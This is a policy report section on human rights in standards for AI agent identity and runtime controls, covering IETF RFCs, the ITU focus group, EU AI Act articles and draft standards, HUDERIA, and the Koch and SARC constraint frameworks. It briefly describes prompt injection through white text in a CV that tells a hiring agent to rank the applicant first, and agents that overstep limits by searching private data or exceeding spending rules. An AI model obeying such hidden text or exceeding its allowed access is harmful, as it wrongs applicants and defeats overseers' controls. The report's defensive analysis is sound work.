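Formal standards bodies have the set procedures that Agent Baseline lacks. Since 2014, a group of researchers and engineers has tried to get one such body to consider human rights in its work on Internet protocols, the agreed rules for exchanging data between computers. Agents will also use protocols to identify themselves to other systems, so those protocols raise the same human-rights questions.

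The Human Rights Protocol Considerations Research Group belongs to the Internet Research Task Force, which does long-term research alongside the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the largest forum for the Internet's technical standards. In a 2016 draft, ten Oever pointed out that the IETF had procedures for protecting privacy and security during protocol design, and proposed exploring similar ones for human rights. The group published its first guidelines in RFC 8280, *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (ten Oever and Cath, 2017). Grover and ten Oever updated them in 2024 in RFC 9620, *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations*.

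These two RFCs (Requests for Comments) are informational documents from a research group, not standards, although the IETF publishes its standards in the same series. The newer one states that it is not an IETF product, and protocol designers do not have to answer its questions. Grover and ten Oever acknowledge that human-rights impact assessments of protocols are "neither standardized nor implemented".

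### From a right to a question

The method first selects the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and in the treaties based on it, that communication technology is likely to affect. It then relates these rights to technical properties and turns each property into questions for the designers. RFC 9620 groups the questions under 20 headings and a final catch-all. The table paraphrases one question from each of four headings.

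| Property | Question for the designers | Rights listed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | What does the protocol reveal to each party, including those in between? | Privacy, security |
| Anonymity and pseudonymity | Can users change their identifiers without disrupting the protocol? | Non-discrimination, expression, political participation, assembly and association |
| Accessibility | Does the design work for everyone? | Non-discrimination, assembly and association, education, political participation |
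| Censorship resistance | Are there choke points where someone could easily block content? | Expression, political participation, cultural life, assembly and association |

The Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a website's name into a numerical address, shows how a protocol's design can affect human rights. In the original version, a computer sends the name unencrypted. This affects privacy, because anyone on the route can see which site the user wants, and freedom of expression, because a censor can use the name to decide which requests to block. Newer versions reduce both problems by encrypting the request.

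The lists of rights are prompts and have gaps. For example, the list for anonymity leaves out privacy, although most of the explanation under that heading is about privacy.

Reviewers can work through the questionnaire or read a draft closely for effects that the questionnaire misses. They can also interview the protocol's designers, interview people it affects, or study how existing software behaves. The group has tried all five methods, often in combination. A review can happen at any stage, but one submitted during the IETF's last call for comments is less likely to change much.

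RFC 9620 doesn't recommend a design, because IETF protocols vary too much for general advice on how to use data or balance rights against other goals. Two teams could answer every question in it honestly and still build very different protocols. An assessor could check whether a team had answered the questions, but not whether its protocol respects rights.

### What the reviews have changed

There is very little evidence on whether the reviews work. Grover and ten Oever link to a public collection of reviews and thank five people who conducted them. They say that people inside and outside the group have tested the guidelines, but give no example of a protocol that changed because of a review. Some reviews may still have had an effect, since a designer can act on a comment without recording where it came from.

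Some protocol changes have helped human rights, so design choices do affect rights, but these changes aren't evidence that a questionnaire leads to better choices. In 2015, two years before the first guidelines, the IETF introduced error code 451, which a website can return when it has blocked a page for legal reasons, so that readers know about the block and can challenge it. Most web services have also moved to encrypted connections, but that move had its own causes, including revelations of mass surveillance.

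The IETF keeps successive versions of its drafts, so a researcher could compare the text before and after each review and ask the designers about any changes. It would take little work to find out this way whether a standard for agents should include the method.

### Three questions for an agent-identity protocol

In a hypothetical example, a draft protocol gives every AI agent a permanent number. The agent sends this number with every request, and a public register lists it beside the name of the person the agent acts for. A tenant uses her agent to ask a legal-aid service about her landlord, book an appointment at an HIV clinic and register for a union meeting.

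Reviewing a protocol for confidentiality means checking what it reveals to each party. Here, every service can use the number to look up the tenant's name, even a site where the agent only reads a public page. If services check the register each time an agent calls, the register's operator also learns which services the tenant uses. Encrypting the number in transit would hide it from outsiders, but not from the services or the operator. The agent could instead prove that a known provider vouches for it, and give the tenant's name only to a service that needs it, such as the clinic.

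**Anonymity.** The identifiers are persistent and the agent uses them in more than one context, so removing names from the register would not be enough. The clinic and the union could still match their records by number, and once one service knew her name, every service that shared data with it could know it too. Grover and ten Oever warn against disguising an identity by hashing it. A hash function always turns the same input into the same scrambled output, so if the number were calculated from her email address, anyone could hash a list of known addresses and look for a match. A separate random number for each service, replaced regularly, would protect her much better.

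**Can an injured person get a remedy without a disproportionate loss of privacy for others?** Suppose the tenant's agent posts a false accusation against a dentist. A permanent number lets the dentist find out who is responsible and whether the same agent has harmed anyone else. If the agent uses changing numbers and nobody keeps a record of them, the dentist may have nobody to hold responsible. Shany (2025) warns in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* that difficulty in identifying a responsible person may erode the right to an effective remedy. Grover and ten Oever give more weight to the loss of privacy. They consider attribution to individuals "most likely not consistent with human rights" because attaching personal details to everyone's traffic might identify a few wrongdoers but would take away all users' privacy.

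As a compromise, the agent's provider could keep a private record of which numbers belonged to which customer. The dentist could send the provider the number and the time of the post. The provider could then stop the agent without naming the tenant, and disclose her name only if a court ordered it to. The dentist would have a way to seek a remedy, and the clinic and the union still could not match their records.

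It also makes the provider's record valuable to thieves and to governments that want to find critics. Deleting the record quickly reduces this risk, but some harms are discovered late. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, so a provider that deleted such records after 30 days could not have helped. A standard would have to specify a retention period, and any period will leave some users at risk and some victims without the records they need.

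The conflict is much milder when a company runs the agent for its own business. Hugging Face needed to know that the agents in its systems came from OpenAI, but not which employee had started the test. An identifier that names the company gives victims someone to contact, and the company can keep its own record of who launched each agent. NIST's tenets call for every agent to be traceable to whoever launched it. A baseline could apply that rule fully inside a company but let outsiders trace a consumer's agent only as far as its provider.

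### Whether engineers should judge rights

Choosing between the dentist's remedy and the tenant's privacy is a legal and political judgement, and there is a reasonable case that a technical body should not make it. Its members are unelected and are mostly engineers and scientists. Unlike a court, which weighs competing rights using the facts of a particular case, a protocol designer has to choose for millions of cases that haven't happened yet. Engineers willing to make the judgement will also find little help in existing texts. According to Shany, most international documents on AI and human rights offer either abstract principles or very technical rules that are not written in the language of rights.

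Some opponents go further, arguing that standards are not political, that considering human rights would slow standard-setting down, and that it might raise the cost of new products. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) recorded these arguments in *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023), a study of standards bodies requested by the UN Human Rights Council.

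Chatham House, a policy institute, argues that human rights are not too vague to guide technology, because courts and UN bodies have long experience balancing competing interests. This answers the objection about vagueness better than the objection that reviewers lack expertise, since someone still has to know how to balance those interests.

Protocol designers affect human rights whether or not they discuss them. OHCHR notes that the design of the DNS makes it one of the main places to block access to websites. Weaknesses in two other basic protocols, TCP and HTTP, contributed to mass surveillance programmes. In *RFC 9620*, an engineer's review of the guidelines, Bortzmeyer (2024) argues that protocols cannot be neutral because they have concrete effects on users, and that nobody would develop them otherwise.

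Engineers can accept this argument and still leave judges to decide when to reveal who is behind an agent. But a standards body's design determines whether anyone has to go to court to find out. If the number is public and permanent, an employer or an abusive former partner can look up the name without asking anyone. OHCHR raised a similar concern that proposed permanent device identifiers would allow pervasive tracking and make it easier to shut off particular devices. Designers without a mandate to decide when a name should be revealed should prefer a protocol that leaves that decision to the law. OHCHR says governments keep their human-rights obligations even when they let standards bodies fill in the details of legal requirements.

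### Who takes part in writing standards

OHCHR found that people from large companies in a few high- and middle-income countries dominate many standards processes. Few human-rights specialists, small firms, civil society groups or people from poorer countries take part. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains web standards, no representative body with published data had a member from Africa or Central or South America. One estimate put women at 15% of IETF participants. In 2022 and 2023, women made up 27% of participants in the standards study groups of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies.

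The IETF's processes are open to the public, yet 38.9% of participants at its meetings were from the United States, according to figures it presented in 2021. Following even one standard can take years of meetings, often with weeks of travel each year. A large company can pay staff to do this, but a tenants' association can't. The detailed discussions are usually in English. Corinne Cath-Speth, who co-wrote RFC 8280, later studied human-rights advocacy at the IETF and described a culture of "rugged masculinity" that excluded women, people from the Global South and human-rights advocates.

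Other bodies also have formal barriers. The International Organization for Standardization admits one member organisation per country, so everyone else must go through that member. At the ITU, governments can object to the membership of particular outside groups, and only governments vote. The annual fee in 2023 was 31,800 Swiss francs for most companies, and 3,975 for universities and small firms from developed countries. Some civil society experts take part by joining a government's delegation, which works only while they agree with that government.

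In July 2025, OHCHR and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which works with technology companies on freedom of expression and privacy, discussed these problems with companies, governments, standards bodies, academics and civil society groups. *Private sector leadership in human rights-aligned standard-setting* (OHCHR and GNI, 2025) summarises what unnamed participants said, so it is evidence of their experience rather than a measurement of these problems. The participants thought openness alone was not enough, and that standards bodies should seek out people who are not represented, help fund their participation and let them take part remotely.

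Attendance also doesn't guarantee influence. Participants pointed out that a dominant technology company can undermine a standard by refusing to implement it. If the few companies behind the most popular agents preferred permanent identifiers, a privacy-friendly protocol could be approved and still go unused. Some of those companies employ human-rights specialists, but OHCHR and GNI report that participants didn't settle how to get them to work with the engineers who write standards.

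Interviewing affected people, one of the review methods in RFC 9620, could help in the meantime because it brings their experience into a discussion without requiring them to attend for years. The reviewer still decides whose views to collect and how to present them, so interviews can supplement participation but are a poor replacement for it.

### The ITU's group on trust in agents

On 9 July 2026, ITU (2026) announced a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. The group will produce common definitions, identity system designs, methods for judging an agent's trustworthiness throughout its life and for connecting different systems, security benchmarks, and a plan for further standards. The Next Web's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) explains that a focus group gathers experts before any formal standard exists, and that the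 results will probably be non-binding recommendations. These recommendations may still matter because governments and companies can adopt them, and early definitions tend to shape later standards.

The group's openness is a clear improvement on ITU's usual rules. ITU says it welcomes "all interested experts", including specialists in policy, law and regulation. But the group reports to ITU's Study Group 17, which writes security standards. The restrictions on outside members apply there, and OHCHR notes that ITU standards need consensus among member states. A civil society expert could therefore help draft a proposal for pseudonymous identifiers but have much less say when governments decide whether to make it a standard.

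OHCHR recommended that standards bodies assess the effects on human rights and look for high-risk projects from the beginning. A system that identifies people and their agents across borders is an obvious candidate for such an assessment. In its announcement, the ITU promises accountability and "meaningful human control" but doesn't mention human rights, and the planned outputs include no human-rights assessment. This is an odd omission for a UN agency whose strategic plan for 2020–2023 recognised the "overarching pre-eminence of human rights". OHCHR and GNI report that the ITU has been developing human-rights training, so it has some expertise.

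The recommendation to publish working documents has had mixed results. The announcement and ITU's web page for the focus group are public, but the parent study group restricted its paper on a related event, ITU's *Workshop on "Designing Trust Management for Agentic AI"* (2026), to users with an account on ITU's document system. The focus group may be more open. If it isn't, someone at a refugee charity could learn that the group is discussing identifiers but not what it proposes.

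OHCHR also advised standards bodies to approach experts and the people a standard may affect. At the end of July, the study group used ITU's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026) to formally invite the OpenID Foundation to join. The invitation was sensible, given the foundation's work on login standards, but it brings in more of the expertise that standards bodies already have. ITU planned the first two meetings for Paris in November 2026 and Geneva in January 2027. Its announcement doesn't mention the travel funds OHCHR recommended for participants with few resources.

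The ITU could quickly copy a model from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops standards for tracing the origin of digital media. Civil society participants there set up a task force on threats and harms within the standards process. A similar task force at the ITU could put the questions about confidentiality, anonymity and remedy to the designers before they settle on an identity system. Permanent identifiers are much harder to remove once thousands of services rely on them than to leave out of a first draft.

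## European law and the technical standards written for it

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, whereas the ITU's group can only recommend an identity system. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. Its method comes from product safety, where a firm that sells a lift has to find out how the lift might injure someone, reduce that risk and keep evidence that it did so. The Act requires the same of a firm that sells a high-risk AI system, which must also look for risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination.

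As of December 2026, these high-risk duties do not yet apply to anyone, and when they do, they will cover few of the agents described so far.

### When an agent is high-risk

The Act classifies a system by its purpose, regardless of how autonomous it is. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* describes two routes to high-risk status. Article 6(1) covers a system that is either a product regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It applies only if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers specific uses listed in Annex III in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

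Neither list covers the purpose of the online shop's coding agent or the employee's travel agent. Hacking evaluations are also on neither list, so the high-risk rules would not have governed the tests behind the summer's break-ins. The hospital agent that sorts referral letters is harder to classify. Annex III includes emergency triage but not routine referrals, although medical-device law might apply if the agent's purpose is medical. An agent that the same hospital uses to rank job applicants is clearly high-risk, because the employment heading covers filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The Act exempts systems that perform some narrow or preparatory tasks, such as converting CVs to a common format, but it never exempts a system that profiles people.

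Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a vendor can't avoid a high-risk classification by dividing the work among several agents. Linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. If one agent summarises CVs, a second scores them and a third sends invitations, the Commission would assess all three together. Having a person approve each invitation wouldn't change the classification. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law.

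Classifying agents by purpose is awkward because a user can give an agent a new purpose in one sentence. A hospital manager might, for example, point a general office assistant at a folder of CVs and ask for the best five. If the assistant's maker never intended it for recruitment, Article 25 of the EU AI Act can make the hospital the legal provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of a firm that sells one. A policy engine that blocks the assistant from the recruitment folder would stop the hospital from becoming a provider by accident.

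The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. It also narrows the term "safety component". Software meant only for convenience, efficiency or automation performs no safety function, even inside a regulated product. The draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems, which predate the amendment, treat dangerous failure as a separate test. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives their example of software that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency but could cause carbon monoxide poisoning if it failed.

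### What six articles ask of a runtime

The recruitment agent reads applications, ranks the candidates and emails invitations. If a public hospital buys it from a software firm, the firm is the provider, because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The hospital is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. The Act does not mention tool calls, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

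| Article | Who owes the duty | What the law requires | What the agent's runtime would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Find, reduce and keep reviewing foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Tests of what the agent can do with each tool, and limits based on the results |
| 12, record-keeping | Provider | Automatic recording of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | A log of each tool call, refusal, ranking and human override |
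| 14, human oversight | Provider | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | A way to reverse a ranking, and a stop that also cancels queued emails |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | Appropriate resistance to errors, faults and attacks | Enforced limits that hold when a CV contains hidden instructions, and a safe response when a tool fails |
| 26, use | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs | Accounts and network rules set up as instructed, and staff with the authority to stop the agent |
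| 27, fundamental-rights impact assessment | Some deployers | Before first use, assess who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and what happens if harm occurs | Permissions and alerts that match the assessment, and a review when the agent's tools change |

Article 27 binds public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess people's credit or price their life or health insurance. The hospital has to carry out the assessment and notify the authority that supervises the market, but a clothing chain that buys the same agent for the same job does not have to do either.

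Most of the technical duties fall on the provider, but the hospital controls much of the runtime. It creates the agent's email account, decides which folders the agent can open and runs the network. Article 26 connects the two by requiring the hospital to follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions require a separate email account that can send messages only to applicants, the hospital breaks the law by connecting the agent to a manager's account. If the only instruction is to "configure access appropriately", each party can blame the other. A standard for agents should therefore require providers to list the runtime settings on which their safety claims depend.

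The logging duty in Article 12 is also open to interpretation. It doesn't explicitly require that the agent be unable to alter its log, and the Act doesn't require keeping a full copy of every CV. The hospital must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless data-protection or other law provides otherwise.

Article 14 describes a stop function that halts the system in a safe state. For an agent, that may take more than ending a process. If someone stops the agent after it has invited half the shortlist to interview, the other candidates may lose their chance. The runtime would need to show the overseer which emails have gone out and let a person invite the rest.

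The cybersecurity part of Article 15 concerns interference by unauthorised third parties, such as a job applicant who uses white text in a CV to instruct the agent to rank them first. If an agent searches applicants' private lives because it has found that this improves its predictions, no attacker is involved, so this falls under risk management instead. A provider that handed the whole runtime to its security team could easily overlook the second case.

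The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so it handles such cases better than the US federal definitions that Anthropic and Microsoft criticised. An agent that systematically rejects women can cause a serious incident even if its credentials are valid, its data is intact and every tool call is within its permissions.

### From a request to a presumption

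Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of cybersecurity but does not specify how a provider can determine whether it has reached that level. A harmonised standard is supposed to supply that detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, describes how slowly standardisation has progressed.

In May 2023, the Commission asked two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC), to write standards for the high-risk duties by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the Commission renewed the request in mid-2025. The new deadline was August 2025 according to the Parliament's briefing and August 2026 according to the Council of the EU, and the standards bodies missed both dates.

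Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) drafts the standards. Its cybersecurity working group wrote prEN 18282 ("pr" marks a draft) to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15. In May 2026 the draft went out for a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. People and organisations in a member country can also send comments without belonging to the national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The enquiry is more open than the drafting, where the barriers to participation described in the previous section are much higher.

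Normally, a second vote follows once the committee has dealt with the comments from the enquiry. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that delayed AI standards could skip the second vote if the enquiry vote was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that the committee would then address the comments in the next version. For example, if a hospital points out during the enquiry that the draft neglects the accounts an agent uses, the first edition can still appear with that gap if enough countries vote yes. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

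CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. But CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* now sets out a plan to make direct publication after a positive enquiry the default for its standards generally. A second vote would take place only if the committee agreed to make technical changes after the enquiry. The committee can therefore still fix a serious gap before publication, but doing so would delay the standard.

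The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that, after publication, it reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Citation creates the presumption of conformity, which means that if the hospital's supplier follows the standard, authorities presume that its agent meets the parts of Article 15 that the standard covers. They can still show that it doesn't. For recruitment systems, the Act lets the provider itself make the first assessment of whether its agent conforms.

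Only one of the requested standards, EN 18286, had been published by October 2026. It covers the provider's quality management, meaning the procedures and responsibilities that keep a company's systems compliant. Compliance with it can show that someone at the company is responsible for testing the agent's sandbox, but not that the sandbox contains the agent. EN 18286 took nearly a year to go from enquiry to publication. At that pace, prEN 18282 would be published in spring 2027, a few months later than the January date in the standards catalogue.

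### What the drafts cover

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) deals with five kinds of attack on AI: poisoned training data, poisoned models, deceptive inputs, theft of confidential information, and exploitation of model flaws. For each, it groups measures by whether they prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control the attack. A separate short clause covers generative AI. The draft also defines indirect prompt injection, which is hidden in documents and web pages, so the doctored CV falls within its subject.

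However, prEN 18282 may not cover the best defence against that CV. The draft covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves ordinary computer security to other standards. Sandboxes, network rules and the agent's passwords are mostly ordinary computer security, but they determine how much damage a fooled model can do. A provider could follow the draft carefully and still sell an agent that works through a manager's own email account. The standard could prevent this through its "control" category, which consists of measures that limit the consequences of an attack. An explicit requirement there to restrict an agent's permissions would bring the runtime within the standard's scope.

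The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is broader in scope. The iTeh Standards preview of *AI Risk Management* shows that the draft counts interference with a fundamental right as a harm, even if the person suffers no loss or never finds out. Under that definition, an agent that reads an applicant's private messages without consent causes harm, whatever it does with them. The draft defines foreseeable misuse to include interaction with other AI systems, which fits an agent that takes instructions from another company's agent. It also provides for consulting with groups that represent the people affected.

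In Germany, public comment on prEN 18282 closed on 15 July 2026, according to the national standards body DIN (2026). Comment on the German and English edition of prEN 18228, the risk-management standard, closed on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the standard's expected publication date. Even if that date holds, the Commission would have only eight months to review and cite the standard before the Annex III duties begin, and providers would have less time than that to apply it.

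A third text, ETSI EN 304 223, is already finished. It comes from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, one of the three bodies the EU recognises for writing European standards. The standard's 13 principles set baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, from design to disposal.

| | prEN 18282 | prEN 18228 | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | AI-specific cybersecurity | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Baseline cybersecurity for AI |
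| **Status in December 2026** | Draft | Draft | Published standard |
| **Presumption under the AI Act** | Only after citation | Only after citation | None, since the Commission's request went to CEN and CENELEC |
| **Separate section on agents** | No | No | No |
| **Most relevant part for agents** | Indirect prompt injection | Misuse through other AI systems | Permissions on other systems |

The ETSI standard comes closest to a baseline for agent runtimes. It requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, to assess the risk of those permissions, and to log the actions of the system and its users. These rules would cover the agent with the manager's email account. But they include no method for testing the permissions, and a provider gains no legal presumption by following them. The hospital could still require the ETSI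 standard in its purchase contract without waiting for the other two.

### The Council of Europe's treaty and HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states that ratify it to ensure that AI systems respect human rights throughout their lifecycle, and to provide for risk assessment and remedies. It covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly or address the risks in another way.

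The treaty enters into force three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. It had not reached that threshold in January 2026, according to EDRM (2026), a professional group for electronic evidence. Once in force, it will bind states rather than software firms, and would affect a hospital mainly through national law. It contains no logging or sandbox requirements that an engineer could test.

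The Council of Europe also publishes HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The *HUDERIA Model* (2025) describes the method as stand-alone guidance with no legal effect. It is not a means of implementing or interpreting the treaty, and its resources set no minimum standards. A hospital, for example, has no legal duty to use HUDERIA and can't claim to have met the treaty or the AI Act by completing it.

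The method is useful because it asks questions that a security assessment would miss. It starts with the context in which the system will operate, and one of its examples is a recruitment tool for the civil service. For the hospital, some of the questions would be:

- Could something other than an AI system meet the need with less risk to rights?
- How many people will the system affect if it works as planned, and for how long?
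- Does past hiring in this field show discrimination that the system might repeat?
- What were the flaws of the process it replaces?

The hospital can use the answers to configure the runtime. If past hiring discriminated against older nurses, the hospital could begin with a small trial, withhold dates of birth from the agent and require a person to send every rejection. HUDERIA treats gradual introduction as a way to reduce harm. The hospital could also reuse much of this work in its Article 27 assessment.

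HUDERIA covers how large, likely and reversible a harm would be, but it includes no criteria for when the hospital should abandon the project. The human-rights questionnaire for Internet protocols has the same limitation.

### Who decides how much risk to rights is acceptable

Article 9 requires the risk that remains after all precautions to be acceptable. Critics fear that private standards committees will end up deciding how much risk is acceptable to, for example, a job applicant's right to equal treatment. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that JTC 21's membership and minutes are not public and that large technology companies dominate the committee's work.

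The draft on risk management partly avoids the problem, because it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level. That leaves the decision to the company that wants to sell the system, which is even less accountable. One provider might accept an agent that misreads 1 in 50 foreign diplomas, while another might allow no more than 1 in 1,000. Both could follow the procedure in the standard, and if the Commission cites the standard, both might claim the presumption of conformity.

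Risk management is also imperfectly suited to protecting rights. The draft defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a minor harm can look acceptable. Under human-rights law, however, an interference with a qualified right must be necessary. If the agent looks through every applicant's social media to improve its ranking slightly, the harm to each person may be small, but the search still fails the necessity test if the CV and an interview would have been enough. Absolute rights allow no balancing. The draft distinguishes between absolute and qualified rights, and an annex discusses criteria for interference with them, but the annex is informative, so following it is optional.

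Defenders of the system reply that the law and the courts have the final word, which is legally correct. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and it received prEN 18228 for review before the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). Discrimination and data-protection law apply to the hospital whichever standard its supplier followed, and the supplier's compliance with a standard does not excuse discrimination. A rejected applicant can ask the hospital to explain the agent's role in the decision and can go to court.

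The reply is less accurate about what will happen to most applicants. Most will never learn that an agent misread their diploma, and few of those who do will sue. Courts usually act after the harm is done, and by then a supplier may have sold the same settings to hundreds of employers. The supplier's criterion will therefore determine the final outcome for nearly everyone affected.

The public should therefore at least be able to see how the standards were developed. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, points out that the Court did not decide whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants. The letter treats harmonised standards as part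 of EU law and notes that they may affect fundamental rights. In November, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a formal request to the Commission for more openness.

It would be better for engineers to decide how to measure an interference with rights and for lawmakers or regulators to set the limit. A standard can specify how to compare an agent's error rates between groups of applicants, how to log each search it makes and how to test the stop button. But the committee that writes the standard has no special authority to decide how many people an employer may wrongly reject. If it has to choose a figure, it should publish its reasons and the objections it received, so that a court or legislature can correct the choice before the next edition.

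## Turning human-rights obligations into rules a runtime can check

Once someone has decided how far an employer may intrude on applicants' rights, software still has to apply that limit while the agent works. It can do this through a runtime constraint, which is a condition that the software checks as the agent runs, with a defined response when the condition fails. Two papers from spring 2026 explain how to derive such constraints from laws, standards and company policies. Both use a purchasing agent as their main example, and neither is specific to human rights.

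The public hospital's recruitment agent is a harder case. Suppose it reads applications, ranks the applicants, searches the web for information about them and sends rejections. The applicants have rights to privacy, to equal treatment and to a remedy if the hospital wrongs them. Neither paper works through such a case, so the hiring rules below are this report's own illustrations of the two methods.

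### Deciding where a requirement belongs

A company can satisfy a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 while its agent runs without meaningful limits, because the standard governs the company's procedures. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes five steps for closing that gap:

1. State the objective, such as "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders".
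2. Rewrite it in seven fields: who acts, the kind of action, what it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence and the responsible owner.
3. Judge whether a runtime can enforce it.
4. Assign it to a layer.
5. Check that it names its evidence and its owner.

The third step is the most useful for human rights. A requirement works as a runtime rule if the harm must be prevented before the agent acts and software can detect the relevant facts in time. The rule must also be precise, need little social or ethical judgement, and leave clear evidence. Runtime checks matter most where mistakes are hard to undo.

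Koch describes four layers. In the first, people set objectives, thresholds and exceptions. The design layer determines which tools and data the agent can access, the runtime layer checks its actions, and the assurance layer covers audits and monitoring. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.

In Koch's purchasing example, the approved-vendor rule and a rule requiring human approval for purchases above €5,000 both score "high" for runtime enforcement. A requirement that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable" scores "low", and Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review. The recruitment agent's main job is ranking people, so the hospital's most important requirement is probably poorly suited to a runtime rule. The scores in the next table are the author's.

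| Requirement for the hospital's agent | Fit with a runtime rule | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Look up applicants only in professional registers | High | Network design, with a check on every request |
| Let a person review each rejection before it goes out | High | A hold in the runtime and a human decision |
| Give men and women comparable chances | Medium | Ranking design, a pause in the runtime, later audits |
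| Intrude on private life only where proportionate | Low | A decision before deployment, or a person |
| Set job criteria that exclude no group without good reason | Low | A decision before the vacancy opens |

### Recording a constraint

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) starts where Koch's sorting ends, with a rule that the runtime will enforce. Each constraint has five fields. The source is the law, contract or policy behind it. The class is hard (never allowed), soft (allowed but penalised) or escalation (a person takes over). The predicate is a condition that software can evaluate as true or false. The last two fields are the checkpoint and the response. *SARC* also requires an operating point, which states the threshold and how many errors in each direction the organisation will tolerate.

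SARC has checkpoints before an action, during it, and after it but before the agent's next step. A fourth component sends cases to a person. Hard constraints should be checked before or during the action, because a later check can't undo something like a sent email.

Besanson's worked example is Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight. For a purchasing agent, he interprets it as a duty to let a manager decide on large orders. The predicate is true if the agent proposes an order of at least €50,000. The runtime then holds the order for up to 600 seconds and refuses it if nobody answers. Neither number appears in the Act, and the organisation chooses both with its lawyers. Besanson acknowledges that lawyers dispute the step from statute to obligation.

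He also supplies a program that compares the agent's log with the list of constraints. It checks that the runtime evaluated every applicable constraint at a suitable point and gave the declared response, and that someone had authority for each action. An assessor can run it without access to the model. It would detect a constraint that the runtime skipped, but not one that misstates the law.

### What the evaluations cover

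Koch reports no experiment. He offers criteria for a future one, including whether a control preserves the meaning of the original objective.

Besanson simulated 1,000 purchase orders 50 times, with an agent rewarded for spending as much as possible. When the company only audited orders afterwards, an average of 26.8 orders per run broke the €50,000 rule. SARC reduced this to zero, but so did two simpler systems that checked the amount before placing the order.

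SARC had 99 breaches of a rolling 24-hour spending limit, against 937 for the nearest comparable system. Besanson explains that only SARC had an instruction to slow spending once the agent crossed the limit, and that the other system would probably have improved with the same instruction. The result supports requiring a declared response for every constraint, but it doesn't show that SARC itself is better software.

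The zero also depends on perfect checks. When Besanson made the checks miss 10% of violations and made enforcement fail 5% of the time, 3.66 forbidden orders per run got through. Real error rates could be much higher in hiring, because "private information" on a web page is harder to detect than an order's amount, which is a number in a field. The simulation included neither recruitment nor prompt injection. SARC referred 160 cases per run to people, which would take 16 hours of staff time at the six minutes per case that Besanson assumes.

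### Privacy as a list of permitted lookups

As with the referral letters under NIST's privacy controls, the hospital can tag each job application with its purpose, such as "assess for vacancy 118", and the policy engine can then block any other use.

Web searches need a second rule. Suppose the hospital decides that the agent needs the web only to confirm that a nurse has a valid registration. In Koch's seven fields, the rule might be:

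```
AUTHOR'S ILLUSTRATION, USING KOCH'S FIELDS

WHO ACTS     recruitment agent, vacancy 118
ACTION       web request
AFFECTS      an applicant's privacy
CONDITION    the address is an approved professional register,
             and the request contains only a registration number
DECISION     allow; otherwise deny
EVIDENCE     time, vacancy, rule number and decision, without
             the text of a refused request
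OWNER        head of recruitment
```

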